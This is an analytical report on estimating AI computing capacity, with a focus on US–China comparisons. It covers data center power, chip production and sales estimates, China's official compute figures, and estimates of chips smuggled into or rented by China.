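The total could also prove too high or too low. About $213.8 billion of it depends on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals, or is open to termination, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments outside the stated total.

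Adding up several companies' figures can also count the same data centers twice. The newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026) found in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, yet by June 30 it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Other companies pay to build most of the data centers Anthropic uses, so many of the buildings covered by its commitments are also included in its suppliers' investment plans.

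These commitments are still stronger evidence than a press release, since Anthropic may have to pay for some of the capacity even if it doesn't use it. But the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what demand will be. Its bill for the next twelve months is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, so it needs further growth or outside money to cover both that bill and its other costs.

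### Stargate Abilene

OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, is a good test of these records because it has so many of them. The developer, Crusoe, has built eight similar buildings there, and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI had six sources on total power, some direct reports and others estimates based on cooling equipment or chips. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value, which gives about 1.2 GW for the campus.

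Other evidence supports a figure near the bottom of the range. Crusoe reported 103 MW of IT power per building. Multiplying by 1.4, Epoch's usual ratio for a site like this, gives 144 MW. A figure of 190 MW would require cooling and other overheads to use 84% as much power as the computers, which is hard to believe. The campus also has a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW substation, which together could supply 150 MW per building.

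The permit for Abilene's on-site gas plant would, on its own, have led to an underestimate of the campus's power needs. Cleanview, citing permit documents, reports that the plant has an initial capacity of 360 MW. That is less than a third of what the campus needs, because Abilene also draws power from the grid.

The opening dates were harder to estimate than the size. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* relies on different evidence for different buildings:

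| Buildings | Estimated start of operation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | Crusoe's announcement and a satellite image |
| 2 | December 2025 | Completion date in a state filing, consistent with images |
| 3 and 4 | May 2026 | Images from March and an Oracle post from April |
| 5 and 6 | September 2026 | Oracle's statement that six buildings were ready |
| 7 and 8 | November 2026 | The pace of construction at Building 3 |

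A state filing gave late March 2026 as the completion date for Building 4 at Abilene, and from above the building looked complete. On April 17 Epoch AI published a report that counted four buildings as operational. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was running at the site, which matches the IT power of only two buildings, so Epoch had credited the site with twice its real capacity. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it then moved the opening dates of Buildings 3 and 4 from April 1 to late May, and those of the last two from July to November. The November date is still an estimate, as Oracle has not said when those buildings will open.

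A project can also change hands. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on a 900 MW site next door. This change would make a forecast of OpenAI's capacity at Abilene badly wrong but would affect a forecast of American capacity much less, because another American company took over the space.

### Power for Chinese data centers

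Few Chinese data centers have a public record like Abilene's, and Cottier and Bye had to estimate Horinger's power from images. Epoch AI notes that permit publication varies between local governments and especially between countries. Company law does not require Huawei to publish a prospectus like SpaceX's, because Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange. China's ample grid power may also mean fewer on-site gas plants, and some of the most detailed permits in Texas are for such plants.

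Figures for China's total electricity supply are much better. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity by 2030 (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). OpenAI has warned that this "electron gap" threatens the American lead in AI. Elon Musk has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because of its electricity.

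A rough calculation shows that China's total electricity generation is a poor guide to its AI capacity today. The annual total of 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours averages about 1,210 GW. Horinger gets about 476 H100e from each megawatt of IT power. At that efficiency, all 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's central estimate for China would need about 8 GW, including cooling and other overheads. That is less than 1% of China's average generation, and the true share is lower because some of those chips are abroad. The American share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about 14 million H100e, would need around 42 GW at the same efficiency, or 3.5% of China's average generation. China could already power that much compute on Huawei chips, but Huawei cannot yet make enough of them.

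Electricity could matter more in a few years. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies. If American developers have chips they can't power while Chinese chip production grows, China's advantage in electricity will start to matter. Cheap, plentiful power also makes inefficient chips less of a handicap. However, OpenAI has an interest in stressing the danger, since it wants the US government to help get power plants built faster.

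### Monitoring the load on the grid

Electricity records could also help find chips that are already running. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studies which undeclared AI chips American utilities could detect. Such chips tend to draw power around the clock, while most businesses use much less at night. Parshall calculates that even 16 H100s, with their servers and cooling, would use about as much electricity as 20 households, and that a load like this on its own meter would nearly always stand out. In less clear cases, inspectors would need to visit sites. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios they would make about as many visits as the American workplace safety agency, which makes around 30,000 a year.

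Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, the power company BC Hydro compared readings from its lines and meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut annual theft by more than 80%. Parshall's results for AI chips come from calculations, building statistics and recordings, including data from one university campus, so a search across a national grid could be harder.

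Power readings might also show what the chips are doing, but this is less certain. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this would probably be difficult against a state with large resources, though more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Parshall cites newer work which found that training and serving models produce different patterns of power use over time at a facility's meter. That is encouraging, but it would be harder to tell them apart if a state wanted to deceive inspectors.

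Outside analysts can't do this kind of search because the detailed readings belong to utilities and their customers. The United States could examine its own grid, but it would need Beijing's cooperation or espionage to examine China's.

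## How well can outsiders count a country's AI chips?

Surveys of known sites miss too much to give a national total, so most estimates of a country's AI compute start with the companies that make and sell the chips. Analysts can divide a chip designer's revenue by its prices, calculate how many chips the supply of components allows, or track shipments through customs. Others try to count buildings across the whole country. The resulting figures for China conflict, in good part because they measure different things.

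### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports every quarter how much it earned from AI computing equipment. An analyst who also knows which chips it sold, and at what price, can work out the number:

Chips sold = revenue from the chip ÷ average price per chip

The H20 is a good example because Nvidia made it for China, so the sales figures concern a single country. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the spring of 2025, before Washington blocked further exports. Epoch AI collected reports of the price and settled on a range of $10,000 to $13,000 for that year, with a middle value of about $11,400:

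$4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 404,000 chips

The range of prices implies between 354,000 and 460,000 chips. At 0.15 H100e each, the middle figure is about 60,000 H100e. Analysts cited by Reuters estimated that roughly a million H20s shipped in 2024. Adding the middle figure gives a total of about 1.4 million, close to the 1.5 million that ChinaTalk uses for the whole time the chip was on sale.

Counting Nvidia's worldwide sales is harder, because the company doesn't consistently break down its revenue by chip and sells some chips inside complete servers, which cost more. Outside estimates can be checked against figures from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If each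 Blackwell is worth about 2.5 H100e, the model's total is about 7% below Huang's. This comparison makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch had adjusted its Hopper prices partly in response to Huang's figures.

The method works less well for companies that design chips for themselves. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom and doesn't publish the price. Epoch AI estimates a price of about $12,000 for the newest TPU by adding Broadcom's probable margin to an estimated production cost. One research firm puts the price at $8,000. If that's right, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

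Amazon uses its Trainium chips in its own data centers, so analysts can't estimate the number of chips by dividing sales revenue by price. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based largely on the size of two data centers that Amazon had built for Anthropic. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed number, even though analysts have far more records to work with in the United States than in China.

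### Limits set by memory and packaging

An AI chip needs a piece of logic to do the arithmetic, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them closely together. Very few companies supply these parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the logic and does the packaging for the leading American designs, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory. A designer can't ship more chips than its share of the memory allows, so the supply of parts sets a ceiling:

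Maximum number of chips = memory stacks available ÷ stacks per chip

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are the most useful components to track because manufacturers produce them almost exclusively for AI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and 80% to 85% of TSMC's advanced packaging once the packaging shortage had eased. An analyst who tracked only logic wafers would learn little about AI, because these companies used only about 11% of the most advanced ones. Most go into phones, PCs and other products.

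If four American companies take nearly all the memory, little is left for Chinese chip designers to buy, but they may have stockpiled some. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American controls closed off the market. If a chip needed eight stacks, that month's shipments would be enough for 875,000 chips, more than Huawei's estimated output of Ascends in 2025. The ceiling for China therefore depends on how much of any stockpile is left, which outsiders don't know.

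Packaging data gave a better estimate of Amazon's chips than its buildings did. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. After Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI revised its figure for 2025 deliveries to about the same number. One good forecast doesn't prove the method, but packaging allocations relate directly to chips, while the estimate from Amazon's buildings also required a guess about what share of the chips was elsewhere.

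### Customs records and national shares

Revenue and components show how many chips exist. To find out where they went, Epoch AI combined customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. In results published on October 27, 2026, it estimated that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The method uses the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, as *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains.

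The American share of AI compute is still growing. 何 reports that the United States received 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, so its average chip has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere. Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips, partly because of export controls.

The accuracy of customs records depends on what traders declare, and two countries' records of the same trade can disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Customs records also don't show who uses a chip after it arrives.

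### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips, and its chips are among the hardest to count because it doesn't publish sales figures for them. Its smaller rival Cambricon is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange and reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI used the revenue from Cambricon's cheap embedded chips to estimate that it sold about 7,200 of them, leaving roughly 110,000 AI chips for data centers. For Huawei, Epoch AI had to choose between analysts' estimates.

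The analysts differ more about which chips Huawei made than about how many. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of the newer Ascend 910C and 152,000 of the older 910B, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. SemiAnalysis's total is only 15% higher, but the 910C has more than twice the arithmetic speed of the 910B. At the conversion rates ChinaTalk uses, SemiAnalysis's figures come to about 550,000 H100e and Bernstein's to about 390,000, a difference of over 40%. Bernstein's figure is below Epoch AI's range for that year, which is 450,000 to 620,000. Epoch relies on SemiAnalysis's more detailed count, but giving Bernstein some weight would widen the range downward.

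*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying a quarter by a seventh gives about 3.6%, hence the estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects even less from Huawei. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, relays its forecast that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million forecast for the United States. Somala and Bye's figures imply about 214,000 B300 equivalents, a third more than the top of that range. The disagreement matters for judging how fast China's own industry is growing, but it hardly affects the comparison with the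 United States, because American production would be more than thirty times Huawei's even at the higher estimate.

Huawei's later output depends mainly on memory. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei has no access to foreign memory, its production could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, both in chip performance and in the amount of compute it produces.

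### ChinaTalk's tally

To estimate how much compute China can use, ChinaTalk adds up four sources of chips:

| Source of the chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

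Estimates of legal purchases have the narrowest range because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts and made special versions of their chips for China. Huawei accounts for over three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of compute in China, at least in rated speed. ChinaTalk's figures support this only for legal sales, with about 700,000 H100 equivalents from Huawei and 440,000 from Nvidia. If most of the smuggled chips are also Nvidia's, its total is still higher than Huawei's.

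The ends of ChinaTalk's interval for the total, 1.8 and 4.8 million H100e, equal the sums of the four estimates' lower and upper ends. That is too wide for a 90% interval unless the four estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million. A companion ChinaTalk estimate, inferred from the compute needed to train and run China's models, is also about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

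The customs-based estimate and ChinaTalk's tally nearly agree about the chips inside China, at 10% and 9% of the world total. ChinaTalk's full tally is 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of a world total of 20 million, but it includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, which customs officers would have recorded in other countries. Without them the tally is 1.8 million. The two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk takes many of its sales figures from Epoch AI. The match would also be partly luck if the customs method misses smuggled chips, which make up a quarter of the 1.8 million.

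### New chips in 2026 and the H200 licenses

China's own production should add a lot in 2026. If all 1.5 million of Huawei's chips were Ascend 950s, which have about half the performance of an H100, they would add 750,000 H100e. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Epoch AI. If those chips had the same rating as its current model, they would add another 130,000 H100e. These are production forecasts and targets, so Chinese data centers could receive considerably fewer chips by the end of the year.

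The biggest uncertainty is the H200, an H100 with more memory. From October 2022, American policy was normally to refuse licenses to export such chips to China. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese buyers, with the Commerce Department reviewing applications case by case and the government taking 25% of the revenue (Pensalwar, 2026, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*).

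American permission didn't guarantee that the chips would enter China, because Beijing also restricts imports. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. Beijing had let some through but had not approved large-scale imports, and several big Chinese internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each. The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the stockpile amounts to roughly 600,000 H100e. By ChinaTalk's count, releasing it would increase the compute inside China by about a third. Outsiders could not have predicted from satellite images or production estimates whether Beijing would do so.

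The H200 is an older chip but still useful. As of December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters mainly used Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, according to the Institute for Progress.

The new policy also makes China's legal purchases harder for outsiders to count. Nvidia sold the H20 only to China, so all H20 revenue came from Chinese buyers. It sells the H200 worldwide, so an analyst now has to find out how much of the revenue came from China. The American government should know much more, since it issues the licenses and takes a share of each sale.

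### Why estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15

Everlyn and colleagues, who reported this spread in published estimates, compare their own figure of over 24 GW for China with 56 GW for the United States at the end of 2026. China has 43% as much as the United States by that measure, but only 14% as much in the customs-based estimate of AI compute.

Both can be right, because the 24 GW covers data centers of all kinds, including those that store files, run websites and process payments. At Horinger's efficiency, the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China would need about 5.3 GW, including cooling and other overheads, or roughly a fifth of the total. A gigawatt also provides less computing in China, because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's.

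Estimates also depend on whether they include data centers that don't exist yet. The 24 GW excludes about 20 GW of planned capacity with a delivery date and another 30 GW that companies have only announced. Adding all three gives 74 GW, about fourteen times the 5.3 GW that the AI chips need. Different definitions alone could therefore explain almost all of the disagreement, even among analysts with the same facts.

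Surveys that cover only large AI sites, by contrast, undercount chips. Epoch AI's July survey covered just over 60 sites worldwide, only three of them in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about Chinese computing is scarce. Its staff left China out of a chart of planned clusters.

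The date of an estimate matters almost as much as its definitions. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson calculates that the world's AI compute doubles about every seven months, so two estimates made seven months apart could differ by a factor of two and both be right.

### China's official figures

The Chinese government publishes its own total for "intelligent computing power", its term for computing capacity suited to AI. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, told a State Council press conference on April 21, 2026 that this capacity stood at 1,882 exaflops at the end of March (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second.

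Converting this into H100e requires knowing the numerical precision. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. If the official figure is for 16-bit numbers, then:

1,882 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.9 million H100e

If the announced figure is for 8-bit numbers, the result is only about 950,000. The announcement as reported doesn't give the precision. The blog post *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, by 0dev, reports that a later official figure, for July 2026, was for 16-bit numbers. This is weak evidence that the earlier figure was too.

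Earlier figures appear in 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), which reports a speech by another vice minister, and CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), which cites a report by the National Data Administration. Together they form a short series:

| Date | Agency | Official figure (exaflops) | H100e, if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | Industry ministry | 788 | 0.8 million |
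| End of December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| End of March 2026 | Industry ministry | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| July 2026 | National Data Administration | 2,450 | 2.5 million |

On the 16-bit reading, the March figure is very close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China. The growth is harder to explain. The industry ministry's figures rise by about 1.1 million H100e in nine months, yet Huawei made only about 530,000 in all of 2025, and legal sales of the H20 had ended that April. Smuggled chips and smaller Chinese suppliers could account for some of the difference. Officials may also have started counting chips that were already there, or data centers may have been slow to install chips they had bought earlier.

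Reading the ministry's figures as 8-bit would halve the growth and bring it close to Huawei's output, but the total would then be only about half of ChinaTalk's count. Neither reading fits all the evidence. A short note from the ministry stating which precision it uses and which chips it counts would resolve more of the uncertainty than further outside estimates.

### What remains after the units agree

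Analysts disagree partly because they don't know how many 910Cs Huawei has made, how much foreign memory it has left, or how many chips reached Chinese companies through unofficial channels. They also know little about how well Huawei's chips work in practice. ChinaTalk notes that Huawei's hardware has yet to appear in ClusterMAX, an independent rating of computing clusters, so the H100e figures for it are based on rated speeds.

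Even an exact count would include chips that nobody is using. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, found that use of China's AI data centers varies widely, and that those built by local governments and state-backed investors in particular need to deliver more value. ChinaTalk also doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years, so some of the A100s that Chinese firms bought before the first controls in 2022 may already have stopped working. Those early purchases total only about 62,000 H100e, but the much larger numbers of H800s and H20s that followed will reach the same age over the next few years.

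## How much do smuggled and rented chips blur the count?

Smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total for China and cause most of its uncertainty. A smuggled chip runs in a Chinese data center, though the seller's records may still list it in Malaysia or Singapore. A rented chip is in another country, but Chinese engineers use it over the internet.

### The known smuggling cases

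The most detailed public estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It begins with diversion, the redirection of legally sold chips to buyers barred from having them. Epoch collected allegations from 2024 and 2025 in indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 | Indictment |
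| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Reported gap between imports and inventory |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Nine others | about 25,000 | about 28,000 | Court documents and press reports |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 89% of the compute in this list, and neither had been proven when Epoch AI compiled the list in April 2026.

The US Justice Department indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, in servers, to a pass-through company that sent them on to China. Prosecutors specifically place only $510 million of servers in China, from April and May 2025, though they allege that most of the servers went there. At the same price per unit of compute, $510 million would buy about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the figure in the table.

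Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's records of the equipment at Megaspeed's data centers covered only about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, which may have gone to China, been in storage, or been at a site that Nvidia had not recorded.

Investigators have taken the suspicion seriously. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and that Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers exported through its territory to Malaysia. These reports do not establish how many chips reached China, if any did.

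The Hao Global figure is better supported, because the plea deal indicates that the chips reached China, but it makes up less than 1% of the total.

### From known cases to a total

Some allegations are probably wrong, and some smuggling has never come to light. Epoch AI adjusts for both:

Smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Using the midpoints of these ranges lowers the total from 282,000 H100e to about 190,000. Epoch also reduces every allegation by about 20% to allow for inaccurate reporting, which leaves about 150,000.

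The detection rate is the share of smuggling that journalists or authorities have noticed. Epoch's median estimate of that rate is about 25%, so a detected 150,000 would imply a total of 600,000. Epoch itself runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range. The median result is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

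Nearly all of that width comes from the detection rate, which Epoch puts between 10% and 80%. Dividing 150,000 by 80% gives about 190,000, and dividing it by 10% gives 1.5 million, so varying this one number almost reproduces the whole interval. (A footnote in the same study puts the upper limit at 60%, which would raise the low result to 250,000.)

No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch used the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) as guides. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can also trace earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to smugglers nobody has caught.

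A single discovery can also change the estimate substantially when two cases dominate the list. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro indictment and 312,000 after it. More enforcement could also raise the estimate. *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports that the United States plans to increase its export control officers abroad from eight in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026, and to 65 a year later if Congress funds them. The additional officers would probably uncover more cases even if smuggling stayed the same, and an analyst who still assumed a 25% detection rate would then overestimate smuggling.

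### The market inside China

Smuggled chips also need buyers, and selling them is legal within China. Vendors can therefore advertise, which allows journalists to count them. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores a month later. Epoch AI uses such reports for a second estimate:

Smuggled chips = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through vendors

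If 75 vendors sold an average of 2,000 chips each in a year, together they would sell 150,000. Some companies probably arrange their own imports, so Epoch's median estimate is that 82% of the chips pass through vendors, which would raise the total to about 183,000.

Sales per vendor are the weak point in the estimate. Epoch's range for a normal year is 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor, following earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Reporters heard of orders for 200 or 300 chips and of one for 2,000, while many sellers handled only dozens a month. Epoch raises the upper limit to an annual rate of 40,000 for the spring and early summer of 2025, when the US government had blocked sales of the H20. One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

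Advertisements give only a rough idea of the stock. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a search of three Chinese marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. The quantities on offer implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS says these data are probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

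The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch averages the results of the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion method because the indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined median is closer to the resale figure, even though that figure has the smaller weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values that pull the average up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because Epoch used several of the same cases in both methods and the Supermicro servers may overlap with chips that reporters saw on sale.

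### Estimates that share their sources

CNAS had earlier estimated smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch AI puts their figures beside its own:

| Year | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 chips, 103,000 H100e | 169,000 chips, 159,000 H100e |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 chips, 312,000 H100e | 280,000 chips, 480,000 H100e |

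Epoch counts 24% more smuggled chips than CNAS for 2024 and 30% more than ChinaTalk for 2025, but its compute estimate is 54% higher in both years. The compute gap is larger because Epoch assumes a more powerful mix of chips. It thinks smugglers handled fewer of the old A100s in 2024 than CNAS assumed, and that about half the chips in 2025 were the newer Blackwells. The Supermicro indictment and a Financial Times investigation both support the view that a large share were Blackwells.

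CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in other countries and send them to China. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company, order large numbers of chips from server makers, and send a portion on to China, much as investigators now suspect Megaspeed of doing. The resulting estimates for 2024 ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

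The rough agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch's resale method uses CNAS's ranges. All three also rely on largely the same newspaper investigations, so if the reporters overestimated the market, all three estimates are probably too high.

### Customs records and small shipments

Trade records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade. The Supermicro servers cost about $17,700 per H100e. If the whole gap were smuggled servers at that price, it would represent about 180,000 H100e, or just over a quarter of Epoch's median for all routes. That is consistent with the median, but also with a total half or twice that size, because other routes could carry any amount.

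The direction of the mismatch fits smuggling, since a smuggler has good reason to hide a shipment's destination when it leaves Malaysia and less reason to hide its contents from Chinese customs. The gap may still have innocent causes, such as goods traveling through a third port. It may also miss some smuggling, since CNAS cites reports of sellers labeling shipments as tea or toys.

One country's export records show little about where computers end up. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Some of those machines may have continued to China, but Malaysia was also building data centers fast. The Chinese business magazine Caijing reports in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) that contracted data center capacity in the state of Johor grew from under 400 MW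 at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 GW.

C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for individual transactions. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025.

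The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain around 440 chips. That brings the total C4ADS documented to roughly 500, about 0.1% of the 466,000 that Epoch estimates. C4ADS expects its count to be far too low because it includes only chips that the documents name. The findings are better evidence of how smuggling works than of its scale. They also show that restricted chips were still reaching Chinese universities in early 2026, after the period that Epoch studied.

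### China's share at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough calculation, which Epoch itself has not published, of how much smuggling matters for China's standing. Epoch says the documented cases total nearly 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of the compute China had bought legally or made at home, which implies a base of about 1.2 million H100e. It also equates 660,000 H100e with about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world stock of about 22 million H100e.

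| Smuggling estimate | Smuggled (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the interval | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 7% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.9 million | 8% |
| Top of the interval | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 13% |

These shares don't account for error in the base or the world stock, so the full uncertainty is larger. Still, ChinaTalk's 9% and the customs-based 10% both fall within the range.

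Smuggling doesn't change who is ahead. If the United States has 72% of the world's compute, it has about eleven times as much as China at the low end of the smuggling estimates and about six times as much at the high end. But the range matters a great deal for judging export controls. Smuggled chips make up about a fifth of the compute in China at the low end and more than half at the high end, in which case the controls would have failed to stop China's largest source of compute.

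A smuggled chip may also be worth less to its owner than a legal one. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them. Chips sold by the dozen are hard to assemble into a cluster for training a large model. However, one broker filled an order for 2,400 H100s, so some buyers can get enough for a substantial system.

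### Renting chips in other countries

Since November 2023, the United States has required licenses for sales of restricted chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Chinese companies could get around the requirement by renting computing time from a foreign company that had bought the chips.

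Renting controlled chips was generally legal until November 2026. Caijing lists the main exceptions: companies on an American sanctions list needed permission, customers could not use false documents or shell companies to hide their identity, and nobody could secretly move the chips to China.

Renting also gave Chinese companies better chips than they could buy. H200 licenses were reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer, while rented capacity had no cap and could include Blackwells (King, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, 2026). China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to rent 100,000 processors from Oracle in Southeast Asia, and that ByteDance and Alibaba were seeking similar deals. If Tencent's processors are Blackwells worth 2.5 H100e each, the contract would provide 250,000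 H100e, about three times as much as Huawei's campus at Horinger.

Cloud companies don't disclose how many chips China rents in total, so King estimates an upper limit from the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide through 2025. King subtracts sales to China and to companies without a cloud business, which leaves about 16 million, and then the chips that leading American AI developers use, which leaves about 11 million. Further adjustments bring the limit to 9 million, which China could reach only if it rented every available chip. King's lower limit, based on deals that journalists have reported, is 670,000 H100e, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

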